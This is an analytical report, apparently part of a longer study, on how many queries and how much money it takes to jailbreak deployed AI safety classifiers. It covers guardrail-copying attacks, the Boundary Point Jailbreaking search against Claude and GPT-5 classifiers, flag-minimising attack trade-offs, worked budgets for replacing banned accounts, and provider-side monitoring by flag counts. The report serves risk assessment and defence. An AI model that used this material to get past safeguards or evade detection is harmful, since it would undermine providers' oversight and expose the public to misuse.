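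Carlini and colleagues distinguish between the accuracy and the fidelity of such a copy. Accuracy is how well the copy does the original's job, such as recognising harmful prompts. Fidelity is how closely it matches the original's responses, including the wrong ones. An attacker needs fidelity most, because the aim is to find harmful inputs that the original wrongly allows. A copy that corrected the original's mistakes would be a better classifier, but it wouldn't help the attacker find those mistakes.

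The clearest measurements of fidelity come from very simple classifiers. *Information Design Against Gaming and Learning Adversaries* (2026) tested seven two-way classification tasks, including one that separates toxic online comments from others. In the text tasks, the classifier received a list of 384 numbers that a fixed language model had computed from the words. The attacker sent random inputs, saw only the labels, and used them to train a copy by logistic regression, which separates the two classes with a flat boundary. Fidelity was the share of new inputs on which the copy and the original agreed.

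In theory, disagreement should fall in proportion to 1/√*L* after *L* queries. In six of the seven tasks, it fell as *L* to a power between −0.32 and −0.80, with the exponents clustered around the predicted −0.5. In the seventh, it fell faster. At the predicted rate, halving the disagreement takes four times as many queries. Suppose a copy disagreed on 10% of inputs after 1,000 queries. Reaching 5% would take 4,000 queries, and reaching 1% would take 100,000. At the slowest measured rate, each halving takes almost nine times as many queries.

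The prediction assumes that the copy could match the original exactly, which the attacker can't count on when the original is a large neural classifier whose design is secret. Yao, Xia and colleagues (2025) tried this harder task in *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack*, trying to copy the guardrails of the commercial systems ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Qwen3. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the systems' responses and added new examples where the copy and the original differed most. One training set had 3,600 jailbreak prompts, and the other had 4,200 examples of prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that a model reads. Training ran for up to 600 iterations and cost less than $85 in fees, which would pay for at most 17,000 queries at half a cent each.

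The paper's main result is a "rule matching rate" above 0.92, which comes from a multiple-choice test of values covering nine ethical and philosophical dimensions. The rate doesn't measure agreement on which prompts to block, and a copy could share a system's stated values but flag different prompts.

The other results are less impressive. The copies classified new prompts of the kind they had trained on as malicious or benign with 84% to 90% accuracy. Yao and colleagues also used Llama Guard to rate the toxicity of responses to jailbreak prompts. ChatGPT's responses averaged 0.025 and those of its copy 0.201, eight times as high. For Qwen3 the figures were 0.054 and 0.294. The copies came closer to the originals on prompt injection, and scored slightly lower than them when GPT-4o was the grader.

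It is also unclear what the copies reproduced, because the attackers saw only finished responses from a whole chat system. A refusal could have come from a separate classifier or from the main model's own training, and an attacker trying to locate the classifier's boundary would have to tell these refusals apart.

### Where a copy stops being a good guide

A copy that has high average agreement with the original classifier can still give an attacker mostly false leads. Suppose the copy agrees with the original on 95% of inputs, with its errors spread evenly. The attacker runs 1,000 disguised harmful prompts through the copy, ten of which the original would allow. On average, the copy correctly allows 9.5 of those ten, but it also allows 5% of the other 990, which is 49.5. Of the 59 prompts the copy allows, only about one in six would get past the original.

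With this copy, the attacker needs about six queries to the original for each success, instead of 100. At 99% agreement, half of the apparent successes would be real. But at the 1/√*L* rate, raising agreement from 95% to 99% takes 25 times as many queries.

A gradient search on the copy would probably do worse than one in six, because it would exploit anything that lowers the copy's score, including errors the original classifier doesn't share. Zou and colleagues' suffixes became less effective on hosted models when the search on the surrogates ran too long. A copy trained on ordinary prompts has also learned little about the strange strings such a search produces.

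Copies also do worse on kinds of attack missing from their training data. The copies that Yao and colleagues trained on prompt injection caught 79% to 81% of new injection prompts but only 67% to 72% of jailbreaks. The training data therefore has to resemble the attack the copy is meant to help with, and an attacker looking for a new kind of jailbreak has no such examples yet.

Finally, a copy goes out of date whenever the provider retrains the guardrail or moves its threshold, and the attacker can find out only by sending more queries. For this reason, Yao and colleagues recommend changing the guardrail's policy over time. They also suggest that a copy would make later jailbreaks easier. This is plausible, but they tested only the copies, not attacks built with them.

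## How many queries have deployed classifiers withstood?

The first large tests of Constitutional Classifiers used human attackers rather than search algorithms. In a public demonstration in early 2025, participants spent about 3,700 hours attacking a model protected by the classifiers, in more than 300,000 chats. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani et al., 2026) reports that four participants got harmful answers to all eight target questions within seven days, but only one of them found a universal jailbreak. The other three presumably needed different approaches for different questions.

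One success in 300,000 chats is only a rough guide to how hard a universal jailbreak is to find. Even if every chat had been an independent attempt with the same chance of success, the 95% interval for the average number of chats needed would run from about 54,000 to 12 million. The chats were not independent, because participants could learn from their failures. The total also combines many separate searches, so no participant used anywhere near 300,000 chats.

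Anthropic had already run a bounty programme on a prototype. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to get answers to ten harmful questions and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Based on usage logs, their best estimate is that participants spent 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The abstract's "over 3,000 estimated hours" is the low end of that range. Nobody got all ten answers with even half the detail an unrestricted model would give. The best participant got six answers that were about as detailed as the unrestricted model's.

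An implementation error made one report in that programme look like a universal jailbreak at first. The software let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had correctly flagged an answer. The prototype would also have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, so its record is a poor guide to classifiers that a provider could deploy.

### How long experts take

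The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has tested leading AI companies' safeguards by measuring how long an expert takes to find a universal jailbreak. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compares two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests for help with biological misuse. An expert jailbroke the first in 10 minutes using a publicly known vulnerability. The second took over seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new jailbreak. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer.

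AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested, so the improvement was in the time needed to find one. Seven hours is far less than the 3,700 hours of the public demonstration, but the systems, tests and attackers were all different. AISI's testers are professionals, whereas the demonstration's total combines the hours of many people who may each have started from scratch.

Hours cannot be converted reliably into queries, but the demonstration's participants averaged 81 chats an hour, and seven hours at that pace would be roughly 570 chats. An expert who already has good ideas about where a safeguard is weak may therefore need very few queries, and a provider that watches only for huge volumes of traffic could miss such an expert.

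Progress was also uneven across types of misuse. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on AISI's testing, Davies contrasts five hours for biological misuse with 10 minutes for other harmful content. AISI says such gaps are likely because some classifiers cover only one category of misuse, and because a category with few legitimate uses is easier to block without annoying ordinary users. More capable models were not reliably harder to break. In data from a public attack competition, AISI found that a model's score on a standard capability test explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness.

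The trends report covers models released up to October 2025. A later figure comes from OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, published in April 2026. To guard this model against misuse for hacking, OpenAI used a fast classifier to pick out content about cybersecurity and a slower reasoning model to judge whether to block it. AISI's testers needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including in long tasks where the model acts as an agent. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but AISI could not check whether the final version worked because the version OpenAI provided had a configuration problem.

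The six-hour result in 2026 and the earlier seven-hour result come from tests in different fields, one in hacking and the other in biology, where AISI has generally found the defences strongest. The shorter time therefore does not mean that safeguards had become weaker.

### An automated search using verdicts alone

In February 2026, AISI published the first measurements of an automated search that succeeded against leading deployed classifiers using only their decisions. The method, Boundary Point Jailbreaking (BPJ), improves a passage of text placed before a harmful question by testing changes on inputs close to the decision boundary.

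In November 2025, Davies and colleagues ran BPJ against the Constitutional Classifiers that guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the input classifier that screened requests to GPT-5. Both defences targeted biological misuse. The researchers chose Sonnet over the larger Opus 4.5 because the same defence protected both models and Sonnet was faster and cheaper to query.

They then tried the finished attacks on questions the search had not used. A grader scored each answer against a rubric of specific technical details that a harmful answer should contain.

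| | Classifiers guarding Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5's input classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the system attacked | 27 November 2025 | 6–7 November 2025 |
| Queries used to develop the attack | 660,000 | 800,000 |
| Cost of the queries | $330 | $210 |
| Average rubric score without the attack | 0% | 0% |
| Average rubric score with the attack | 25.5% | 75.6% |
| Best score in 50 queries per question, averaged | 39.9% | 94.3% |
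| Average score with the attack and further prompting | 68% | not reported |

With further prompting, such as asking again, the best-attempt score for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose to 80.4%. Each attempt then took several queries.

A query cost about a twentieth of a cent on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and about half that on GPT-5, well below the half a cent assumed earlier. At half a cent, the two searches would have cost $3,300 and $4,000. A rate limit would have been a bigger obstacle than the cost. At ten queries a minute, the search against Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have taken 46 days and the one against GPT-5 would have taken 56. If the GPT-5 search ran entirely within the two days given for that system, it averaged at least 278 queries a minute.

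#### What the scores mean

A rubric score of 25.5% is the average share of expected details that the answers contained, not the share of questions on which the attack worked. An answer with three of twelve expected details would score 25%, so the average could come from many answers with little detail or a few with a lot. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the average also leaves out attempts that returned nothing. If half of all attempts had returned nothing, for example, counting them as zero would have lowered the average to about 13%.

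The two columns are not a direct comparison of Anthropic's and OpenAI's classifiers. Davies and colleagues used questions supplied by Anthropic for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and wrote their own for GPT-5 to match OpenAI's policies. The attack on Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to get both the question and the harmful answer past the classifiers, while the attack on GPT-5 targeted a classifier that screens inputs.

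Whether 25.5% or even 68% makes a jailbreak universal depends on the definition. FAR.AI requires success on more than 75% of requests, a threshold that can't be applied to an average score. AISI's announcement of the results, *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, relies instead on Anthropic's confirmation that the attack would have met the standard for a universal jailbreak in the company's bounty programme. Anthropic also said that it knew of no earlier fully automated attack that had succeeded against Constitutional Classifiers using black-box access, meaning without the classifier's weights.

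AISI's corresponding claim about GPT-5 is narrower. OpenAI confirmed that it knew of no earlier automated attack on GPT-5's classifier that had succeeded without starting from human-written jailbreaks. The abstract of *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* for the machine learning conference ICML 2026 still includes the claim of being first against Constitutional Classifiers but does not mention GPT-5.

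#### Why 660,000 queries is both a lot and a little

Głuch and Urbanke's theoretical lower bound can be as low as 20 queries, and BPJ's search used more than 30,000 times that number.

However, 660,000 queries is few compared with what the obvious ways to search would need. Detecting a two-point difference between two phrasings took 19,600 queries in the earlier example, so 660,000 would be enough for only 33 such comparisons. A search that changes a few words at a time needs many more comparisons than that.

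Davies and colleagues also compared BPJ with other methods on a simpler classifier, GPT-4.1-nano (a small OpenAI model) instructed to flag harmful requests. BPJ defeated it in 25,000 to 30,000 queries in each of three runs. Drawing random passages in the style of Best-of-N sampling never succeeded during the experiment. A version of BPJ that did not select inputs close to the boundary took about five times as long as the full method, which fits the prediction that verdicts are most informative near the boundary.

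The deployed systems took roughly 20 to 30 times as many queries as the basic one. Some of that difference may come from the task, since the basic classifier had no main model behind it and the search against it used a single short question. But the result suggests that careful training considerably increases the number of queries a search needs, even when it does not make the search impossible.

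In the simple test, as the search against one question went on, the attack also began to work on more and more questions from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, including questions on unrelated topics. Davies and colleagues saw similar generalisation on the deployed systems. An attacker therefore does not need to search over hundreds of questions to find an attack that works on them.

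The average number of queries per question falls quickly as the original search is spread over more questions. With 50 attempts on each of 1,000 questions, the attack on Claude Sonnet 4.5 would average 710 queries per question, including 660 from the original search. With 10,000 questions, the average would be 116.

### The conditions behind the numbers

AISI ran the searches on accounts that were exempt from bans and other enforcement. This condition matters most because BPJ triggers many flags while it runs, and AISI notes that repeated flags on a standard account would probably lead to a ban. The $330 and $210 therefore cover only the queries, and an ordinary attacker would also have to pay to keep access. The experiment shows that the classifiers' verdicts contain enough information to build a universal jailbreak, but not that a member of the public could have collected 660,000 verdicts.

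The bill also excludes labour. AISI spent months researching and developing BPJ, and a researcher at a leading company then needed several weeks to reproduce it, even with AISI's help. AISI left some details out of the paper and released no code or attack strings against the deployed systems. After watching experienced engineers try to implement the method from the paper alone, AISI concluded that they would have to do substantial further research.

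AISI points out that Constitutional Classifiers are meant to stop less skilled attackers with smaller budgets, who would struggle to develop such an attack. By that standard, a specialist government team's success does not mean the design failed. But the protection is weaker than it sounds, because a novice could paste in a finished attack that someone else had found.

BPJ automated only the attack on the classifier. To get past the main model's refusals, the researchers used a separate jailbreak that a person had found. They describe such jailbreaks as much easier to develop than attacks on the classifiers, and finding one was probably a small part of the work for the models of late 2025. The same search could produce a passage that gets past the classifier but that a main model with much stronger refusal training still declines to answer.

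The method also assumes that the classifier is deterministic, meaning it always gives the same input the same verdict. Davies and colleagues did not test the method on classifiers with a lot of randomness. Random verdicts would make it harder to tell whether a change had helped, but the experiment does not show how many more queries the method would need.

AISI shared its findings with both companies at least six weeks before publication. Anthropic and OpenAI each replicated the attack with AISI and developed mitigations specific to it, which they were still testing with AISI when the results were published. The announcement includes no figures on how well the mitigations work. The counts of 660,000 and 800,000 queries therefore apply to the two systems as they stood in November 2025, not to what an attack would require now.

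Retraining a classifier might disable a particular attack string, but an attacker could run the search again on the new version. AISI therefore doubts better classifiers will be enough and recommends adding batch-level monitoring, which looks for suspicious patterns across many interactions.

### Tests of later systems

Developers have since reported stronger defences, but not how many queries those defences withstood. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI describes two rounds of changes. For GPT-5.6, it added classifiers that read the model's internal activations to detect misuse for hacking, and extended its safeguards to cover universal jailbreaks that its own intensive automated attacks had found. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, it concentrated on the main model's refusals.

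On OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of requests and Astra refused 91.5%, so the share that got past the model's refusals fell almost fivefold, from 41% to 8.5%. This improvement comes from refusal training, and the classifiers can still stop a request that the model accepts. A single success rate is also a poor guide to repeated attempts. In its system card for Astra, OpenAI mentions both regression tests, which repeat jailbreaks found earlier, and new rounds of automated attacks. Only the new attacks are evidence of how well the model would resist a fresh search for jailbreaks.

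Anthropic reports results for Claude Fable 5 in hours. Before the model's release in June 2026, the US government, AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's teams spent thousands of hours in total attacking its safeguards. They found no universal jailbreak, and Anthropic still knew of none on 30 June. FAR.AI's tests in July found none either, but they left out adaptive searches like BPJ. Anthropic expects someone to find a universal jailbreak eventually.

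### The June 2026 directive

A much smaller finding led the US government to issue an export control directive on 12 June 2026 that barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The two share an underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic had released it only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, three days after Fable 5's release.

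In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no specific details of its concern. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. It called this "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" and disagreed that such a finding justified withdrawing a model.

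Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June when the government lifted the controls, identifies the source as a report by researchers at Amazon. Their prompts got Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. When Anthropic tested other models on the same material, several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried on the exploit could reproduce the demonstration, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

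Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the report, but one outside expert reached a similar view. On his blog, the software developer Simon Willison quotes Katie Moussouris, chief executive of the security company Luta Security. Anthropic had shown her the report and, she said, was not paying her. According to Moussouris, Fable 5 refused to review insecure code for security problems but agreed to fix it, and the researchers then did further work by hand. She considered this ordinary defensive work that a coding model should do, not a bypass.

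None of these accounts gives the number of queries, so the case cannot be compared with the BPJ results. It also shows that a query count alone is not enough to judge a jailbreak's importance. Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin, so an attack can get past the classifier and still reach only this probably harmless material. Anthropic says the Amazon finding is an example of this.

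Anthropic responded by training a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The 99% figure applies only to that technique, so it does not measure how well the classifier would resist a search for new ones.

After the episode, Anthropic began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft has four criteria: how much capability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how easily it can be turned into an attack, and how easily it can be obtained. A jailbreak that needs many retries each time scores low on the third criterion, while one that took 660,000 queries to find but then worked on the first or second try would score high. The difficulty of finding it would count only under the fourth criterion,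 and only until somebody published the jailbreak.

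## What does an attack cost once flagged queries are counted?

Davies and colleagues' searches cost only $330 and $210 because their accounts were exempt from bans. For an ordinary attacker, every flagged query brings the account closer to suspension, so the price depends on the number of flags as well as the number of queries. *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* expresses this as

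cost = *Q*(total) × *c*₀ + *Q*(flagged) × *c*(flagged),

where *c*₀ is the base cost of any query and *c*(flagged) is the additional cost of a flag. The paper expects the second to be much larger. Its example is a social network. Facebook lets users upload 1,000 photographs at once, so an ordinary upload costs almost nothing, but an upload that the filter catches can lead to a suspended account.

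Suppose one attack takes 1,000 queries, of which 500 are flagged, and another takes 3,000 queries, of which 100 are flagged. If a query costs a tenth of a cent and a flag costs five cents, the first attack costs $26 and the second $8. Counting only queries would make the first attack look cheaper.

### Flags in the image attacks

The researchers counted flagged queries for five decision-only attacks on ResNet-50. Recognising everyday photographs is not a security task, so they treated the correct label as the flagged one. Each count is the median number of flagged queries needed to reach a fixed size of alteration, measured either by straight-line distance or by the largest change to any one pixel.

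| Size of alteration measured by | Attack | Total queries | Flagged queries | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-line distance | OPT | 9,731 | 4,975 | 51% |
| Straight-line distance | Boundary Attack | 4,555 | 3,843 | 84% |
| Straight-line distance | Sign-OPT | 2,873 | 1,528 | 53% |
| Straight-line distance | HopSkipJump | 1,752 | 953 | 54% |
| Largest pixel change | HopSkipJump | 3,591 | 1,789 | 50% |
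| Largest pixel change | RayS | 328 | 244 | 74% |

At least half of every attack's queries were flagged. For each measure of size, the attacks that needed fewer queries also had fewer queries flagged, so earlier researchers had been reducing flagged queries without aiming to.

An attacker who wants fewer flags can choose queries that the classifier will probably allow, but each verdict then gives less information. By the entropy formula, collecting 10 bits takes at least 10 queries and 5 flags if the classifier flags half of the queries. If it flags one in a hundred, the same 10 bits take at least 124 queries, about 12 times as many, but only about 1.2 flags.

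The researchers modified several attacks to make this kind of trade and tested them on three image tasks, one of which was detecting "not safe for work" content. The changes cut flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3. For RayS, flagged queries fell by a factor of 2.1 to 2.5, while unflagged queries rose by a factor of 2.1 to 3.4. The modified RayS also evaded a commercial detector with 2.2 times fewer flagged queries than the original. HopSkipJump gained much less from the trade, because its flagged queries fell by a factor of only 1.5 to 1.8 while its unflagged queries rose by a factor of 350 to 1,400.

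The trade pays when the flags it avoids are worth more than the queries it adds, that is, when

*c*(flagged) / *c*₀ > (queries added in total) / (flags avoided).

Applying the least favourable RayS factors to the table gives 116 flags instead of 244 and about 402 queries instead of 328. The attacker avoids 128 flags by making 74 extra queries, which is worth it if a flag costs more than about 0.6 times as much as a query. By the same calculation, a flag would have to cost between about 660 and 3,500 times as much as a query for HopSkipJump to break even, depending on which ends of the two ranges apply. The paper estimates that a flag would have to cost roughly 1,000 times as much as an ordinary query, and describes this as realistic where flags are likely to get an account closed.

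### A worked budget

Suppose an attacker without AISI's exemption repeats the 660,000-query search against Claude Sonnet 4.5's classifiers. Suppose also, using invented figures, that the classifiers flag half of the queries, the provider closes an account after 100 flags, and each replacement costs $5. The search raises 330,000 flags and uses up 3,300 accounts, which cost $16,500. With the $330 in query fees, the total is $16,830, or 51 times the query fees alone.

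In this example, a flag costs five cents ($5 divided by 100) and a query costs a twentieth of a cent, so a flag costs 100 times as much as a query. At that ratio, the RayS trade would be worthwhile, but the HopSkipJump trade would not.

The next table changes one assumption at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Assumption | Lower value | Total cost | Higher value | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
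| Number of queries (660,000) | 66,000 | $1,683 | 6.6 million | $168,300 |
| Flags before an account closes (100) | 10 | $165,330 | 1,000 | $1,980 |
| Price of a replacement account ($5) | $0.50 | $1,980 | $50 | $165,330 |
| Share of queries flagged (50%) | 10% | $3,630 | 90% | $30,030 |
| Price of a query (0.05 cents) | 0.005 cents | $16,533 | 0.5 cents | $19,800 |

Raising the price of a query tenfold adds less than a fifth to the total cost, so a provider can't do much to deter this attacker by charging more per query. The number of queries has the largest effect, because it multiplies both the query fees and the cost of accounts. The closure limit and the price of an account matter almost as much. The share of queries flagged can't raise the total as much, since going from half to all of them would only double the cost of accounts.

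A provider could raise the total to about $1.65 million by closing accounts after a single flag, but this would also close ordinary users' accounts. Constitutional Classifiers raised refusals on Claude.ai by 0.38 percentage points. If a classifier wrongly flagged 0.38% of a user's conversations, a one-flag limit would close that user's account after about 260 conversations on average, and a 100-flag limit would close it after about 26,000. People who work in biology or security would reach either limit sooner.

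The budget also assumes that the attacker can always get replacement accounts. If identity checks limited the attacker to 20 accounts, the search would end after 2,000 flags, or about 4,000 queries, which is 0.6% of the queries it needs. Spending more money would not help, so the supply of accounts can matter more than anything in the table.

### Time

At 60 queries a minute, six times the rate assumed earlier, 660,000 queries take 11,000 minutes, or about 7.6 days, using one account at a time. Each account would last 200 queries, a little over three minutes. Replacing the accounts would add 23 days if each replacement took ten minutes, and more than four months if each took an hour.

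A provider can also slow an account down instead of closing it. If every flag triggered a 30-second wait, 330,000 flags would add 115 days of waiting. A user wrongly flagged once would wait half a minute.

Using several accounts at once would shorten the search, but the provider could link the accounts by their similar behaviour. The delay matters most if the classifier changes during the search. At the hypothetical developer that retrains daily, a month-long search would span about 30 new versions.

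### Skill, labour and checking

Labour can cost more than the accounts and queries combined. Assuming a specialist costs $4,000 a week, six weeks of work to reproduce BPJ would cost $24,000, and six months to develop it would cost about $104,000. An attacker can reuse the method on other classifiers without paying for development again, but each new search needs its own queries and accounts.

Searches can also fail. If only one in three produced a working attack, queries and accounts would cost an average of about $50,000 per success.

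The cost of checking that an attack works is harder to estimate, because the checker must know which technical details a correct answer should contain. An attacker without that knowledge would have to hire an expert or find out by trying the instructions.

For some attackers, a skilled person may be cheaper than an automated search. AISI's expert took seven hours to find a jailbreak, which is roughly 570 chats on the earlier estimate. Even if half of those chats were flagged, the 285 flags would require only two replacement accounts, for $10 in total. The labour would cost about $700 at an assumed $100 an hour. The comparison is loose, because the expert and the automated search attacked different systems, and few people have that expert's skill. But it suggests that bans add far more to the cost of automated search than to the cost of a few hours of expert work, which raises too few flags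 for a limit of 100 to matter much.

### One search, many requests

If the search produces a universal jailbreak, the search's $16,830 cost comes to about $17 per request over 1,000 requests, or $1.68 over 10,000. If each request takes 50 attempts and half of them are flagged, it also costs 2.5 cents in fees and $1.25 for the flags.

Suppose the attacker instead runs a separate search of 5,000 queries for each request, again with half of them flagged. Each search costs $2.50 in fees and $125 in accounts, so the universal jailbreak is cheaper for an attacker with at least 134 requests. For ten requests, separate searches are cheaper, at a total of $1,275.

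### Who could pay, and who would bother

An organised criminal group could probably afford $17,000, or even $120,000 including six months of development, and a government certainly could. Either cost would deter most people acting alone. Both also exceed the $15,000 that Anthropic offered for a universal jailbreak in its first bounty programme, so that reward would not cover the search. Selling the result could be more profitable, since a hundred buyers paying $170 each would cover the queries and accounts.

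*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken*, an opinion piece in AI Frontiers, reports that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks in hacking. This is evidence of demand for jailbreaks, but it does not show that anyone outside a research team has paid for a search of hundreds of thousands of queries.

*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) points out that an attacker refused by one model can try another. It estimates that switching from Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol to Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro would cut the cost of finding a universal jailbreak from more than $14,200 to under $300.

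Counting flags would not change this comparison much. About one random combination of techniques in 16 worked on Grok 4.5. An attacker who screened 16 combinations on 8 requests in each of five domains would send 640 queries. If all of them were flagged, at five cents a flag, the attack would cost $32 more. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, where one combination in 56 worked, screening 56 combinations the same way would add $112. Later rounds of testing would add a little more, but both totals would remain far below $16,830.

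Even the better-protected models can be jailbroken. AI Frontiers mentions a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks, although FAR.AI's search had found nothing on that model.

Later measurements still show differences between models. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, run by the AI safety company Gray Swan, estimates the chance that a single jailbreak attempt gets help with chemical weapons. In reports dated November 2026, it put the chance at 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. If every attempt had the same chance of success, a successful jailbreak would take an average of 71 attempts for the first model and 18 for the second. The true averages are probably higher, because some requests are much harder than others. These figures are for single requests, so they can't be compared with FAR.AI's figure for a universal jailbreak.

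Anyone can run open-weights models on private hardware, with no account and no provider counting flags, so *c*(flagged) is zero. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, Gray Swan also found these models generally more vulnerable to manipulation than closed ones.

Switching to a weaker model works only if that model can do the job. An attacker who needs an ability that only the best-protected model has must get past its safeguards or give up. For any other task, the attacker can use whichever capable model is easiest to attack, so one provider cannot make misuse harder by spending more on its own safeguards.

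### Cost per success

A low success rate is less reassuring when attempts take little effort, so some researchers also measure the attacker's effort. Cost per success is the cost of all attempts, including failures, divided by the number of successes. It usually rises faster than the success rate falls.

Suppose an attacker can send up to ten messages per conversation, successful conversations take four on average, and failed ones use all ten. If 75 of 100 conversations succeed, the attacker sends 300 messages in the successes and 250 in the failures, or 7.3 per success. If a better defence lets only 15 succeed, the attacker sends 60 messages in the successes and 850 in the failures, or 61 per success. The success rate falls to a fifth of what it was, while the number of messages per success rises more than eightfold. The monetary cost per success would rise even more if failed conversations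 raised most of the flags.

In *TRACE*, Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026) report both kinds of result for a defence against attacks that spread a harmful request over several innocent-looking messages. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to review the whole conversation before each reply. The model lists signs of manipulation, rates the plausibility of an innocent and a hostile reading of the user's purpose, then answers fully, answers with caution or declines.

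Averaged over seven attacks, the success rate was 14.5%, compared with 31.4% under the strongest competing defence and 74.9% with no defence. Miah and colleagues also report a significant rise in the effort per successful jailbreak. If the effort per attempt had stayed the same, the fall from 74.9% to 14.5% would alone have multiplied the effort per success by 5.2.

TRACE was trained on conversations from five of the seven attacks, though the test used different harmful requests. All seven were existing attacks, so the average does not cover attacks designed for TRACE. In tests of excessive refusal, TRACE complied with 93.3% of requests, so it did not make attacks harder by refusing everything sensitive.

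The cost per success depends on what counts as a success. In the worked budget, one universal jailbreak costs $16,830. If it is used for 1,000 requests, each answer costs about $18, including the cost of using the jailbreak. Cost per success is undefined when no attack succeeds, so FAR.AI could give only a lower limit for its two strongest models.

### How the Frontier Model Forum scores difficulty

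In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, released version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. Kumari's *Explained* lists the framework's four factors: capability gain, capability scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery. The Forum invited comments until 21 December. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* reports that the Forum advised against relying on the framework before then.

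Each factor gets a score from 0 to 3. The first two measure how serious a jailbreak is, and the other two measure how likely someone is to find and use it. The four scores together produce a rating from low to critical. The design closely resembles the draft that Anthropic and its partners published after the suspension of Fable 5.

According to Tom's Hardware, an ease-of-discovery score of 0 means that finding the jailbreak takes very large spending on model use, elevated access or specialised infrastructure, while a 3 means that anyone can look the technique up and use it. BPJ attacked safeguards against biological misuse, which this framework does not cover, but a similar search against a cyber classifier would presumably score 0, since AISI needed accounts that were exempt from bans. The score could rise to 3 if someone published the finished attack.

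A jailbreak that is hard to find can still be a high priority if it gives an attacker major new abilities, because capability gain sets both a floor and a ceiling for the other scores. The ceiling means that a jailbreak offering nothing beyond existing tools rates low, even if anyone can find it.

The published descriptions don't fully settle how much an attack costs. In the worked budget, $330 goes on model use and $16,500 on replacement accounts. An assessor who counted only the cost of queries would conclude that the jailbreak was cheap to find.

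## Can a provider detect the search in its traffic?

A query-budget attack is much easier to recognise from its query history than from any single query. A safety classifier processes the 100,000th query the same way as the first, but the provider can keep a record of them all. That record will contain unusually many flagged queries, because the search stays close to the decision boundary. It will also contain unusually many nearly identical inputs, because the attacker tests each change by comparing versions that are otherwise the same.

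Batch-level monitoring looks for such traces, and AISI counts even a ban for repeated flags as a simple form of it.

Other attacks leave less evidence in the traffic because they send the target fewer queries. Transferring an attack from a surrogate model takes only a handful, and an expert may need only a few hundred chats.

### Counting flags

The simplest monitor counts the flagged queries on each account. Suppose that the classifier flags 0.05% of legitimate queries, the rate that *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports for real traffic, and that each flag is independent of the others. An account that sends 1,000 legitimate queries then expects λ = 0.5 flags, and its chance of getting five or more is

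1 − *e*^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2 + λ³/6 + λ⁴/24) ≈ 0.00017.

Among 10 million such accounts, about 1,700 would reach five flags by chance. An account running a search would get about 500 flags if half of its 1,000 queries were flagged.

If the provider closed every account at its fifth flag, an account running a search would last about ten queries. But if only ten of the 10 million accounts were running searches, more than 99% of the closed accounts would belong to innocent users. A limit of ten flags seems to avoid this, because an innocent account would have about a one in 6 billion chance of reaching it, while a search account would still reach it after about 20 queries.

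That result is too optimistic because legitimate flags are not independent. They fall mostly on people, such as biologists, whose work resembles what the classifier is supposed to block. Suppose one account in 1,000 belongs to such a specialist, and the classifier flags 2% of that person's queries. The average over all users can stay at 0.05% if everyone else's rate is slightly lower, but the specialists' queries are flagged at 40 times that average.

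| Account with 1,000 queries | Share flagged | Expected flags | Chance of 5 or more | Chance of 10 or more | Chance of 50 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | 0.05% | 0.5 | 1 in 5,800 | 1 in 6 billion | practically zero |
| Specialist | 2% | 20 | practically 100% | 99.5% | less than 1 in 10 million |
| Automated search | 50% | 500 | practically 100% | practically 100% | practically 100% |

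A limit of ten flags would close nearly all of the 10,000 specialist accounts among the 10 million. A limit of 50 would keep those accounts open and still close an account running the search after about 100 queries. But a virologist with 10% of queries flagged would reach 50 flags within about 500 queries. The right limit depends on how flags are spread across real users, which only the provider can measure.

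The provider also needs to look at the share of an account's queries that are flagged, as well as the number. A business that sends 1 million legitimate queries can expect 500 flags, as many as the search account gets from 1,000 queries. A small burst of flags is weak evidence of a search by either measure, because a user whose harmless question gets blocked may well rephrase it and try again, producing a few nearly identical flagged queries in a row.

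### Comparing each query with earlier ones

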